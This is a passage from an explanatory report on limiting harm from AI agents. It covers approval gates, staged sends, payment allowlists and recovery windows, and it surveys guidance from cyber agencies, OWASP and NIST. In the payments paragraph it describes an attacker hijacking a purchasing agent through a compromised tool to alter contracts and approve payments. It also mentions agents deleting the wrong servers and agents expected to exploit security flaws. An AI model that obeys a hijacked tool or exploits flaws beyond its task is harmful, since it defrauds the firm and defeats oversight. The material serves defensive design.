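| Removal of cloud servers | The firm can stop a server before deleting it | A recovery window between stopping and deletion | A dry run that compares the servers with an approved list |

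The firm can test the schema migration safely on a branch, and it can make the release easier to reverse by splitting it in two. The first migration adds a new column and keeps the old one. The second deletes the old column a month later, once nothing uses it. If the firm changes a small database once a year, a tested backup and an engineer watching the release may be enough.

The mass email depends on approval because *u* is close to zero. Suppose an agent has prepared a price notice for 50,000 customers. A person can approve the text and the list in several minutes, which is little time for such a large action. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system built for human oversight with a similar rule, which tells a model to require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, including sending an email, submitting a form or making a purchase. After approval, sending the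 first 500 emails an hour before the rest gives customers time to report a broken link, so it can be fixed before the other 99% receive the email. This helps little if the email reveals private data, because 500 disclosures are already serious.

Payments need limits that hold even if an attacker is directing the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

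To keep an agent from paying fraudsters, a firm's payment system could accept only suppliers on a list the agent can't edit, and only invoices that match an existing order. An employee would phone any supplier that appeared to have changed its bank details. The agent could still overpay a genuine supplier, but the firm can usually recover that money by asking for a credit.

When a task involves patient records, the best protection is to give the agent only the data it needs. An analysis of waiting times at different clinics needs dates, clinics and perhaps age groups, but not names or addresses. The hospital can put only the necessary fields in a separate database and block the agent's access to other networks. A person should still check the report, because a row that covers a single 97-year-old patient may identify that patient without a name.

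The server removal is the clearest case for redesign. If the agent stops the wrong server, a colleague will probably complain and the firm can restart it within minutes. The recovery window must be longer than the gap between uses. If a server runs only the month-end billing, nobody may miss it for 30 days, so a 35-day window is much safer than a 48-hour one. At an assumed $8 per disk per month, keeping the disks of 50 stopped servers for 35 days costs about $470. Stopping a server still erases its memory, so the comparison with an approved list remains useful. That comparison would also have caught the error in OpenAI's testing where an agent deleted machines with the wrong numbers.

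### What official guidance ranks and what it only lists

The guidance from the six cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States comes closest to ranking the two approaches. Its conclusion advises organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", but it doesn't rank recovery and containment above restricting the agent. It also calls human oversight and monitoring "essential prerequisites", and the detailed recommendations list minimum permissions, approval, isolation and rollback side by side.

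The agencies want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. They advise organizations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which correspond roughly to *L*, *p* and *u* in the model. The guidance has no formula for combining the three.

The agencies also address shared failures by recommending overlapping layers of protection, several independent monitoring systems, and isolation that keeps agents from writing to the logs. These measures are sensible, but an organization would still have to test whether its layers fail on the same actions.

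The agencies' advice on which tasks to give agents is much stricter than the table above. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, which would exclude the patient records and probably the payments. They also suggest that organizations consider dropping low-value processes instead of automating them, which is similar to elimination in the hierarchy of controls. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August, telling them to keep a person involved to review and approve what agents do. Many companies already use agents for much riskier work, so they need advice on those tasks too.

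OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, puts more emphasis on restricting the agent. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its list for agents in December 2025. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. The article names operational constraints, input validation, least privilege and human oversight, all of which restrict the agent. This emphasis makes sense because the list is concerned with attackers, who may steal data, and a rollback can't undo the theft.

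US standards bodies mostly list measures without ranking them. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with two other US agencies, contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its preparation measures include least privilege, clear task instructions, network limits, single-use infrastructure, and clean versions of systems to restore after an incident. It doesn't rank these measures, but it tells organizations to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently, which is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

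NIST is developing more detailed standards. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is adapting the agency's general catalog of security controls to AI ("super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI). As of October 2026, the project still listed its versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defenses against them, open for public comment until December 18.
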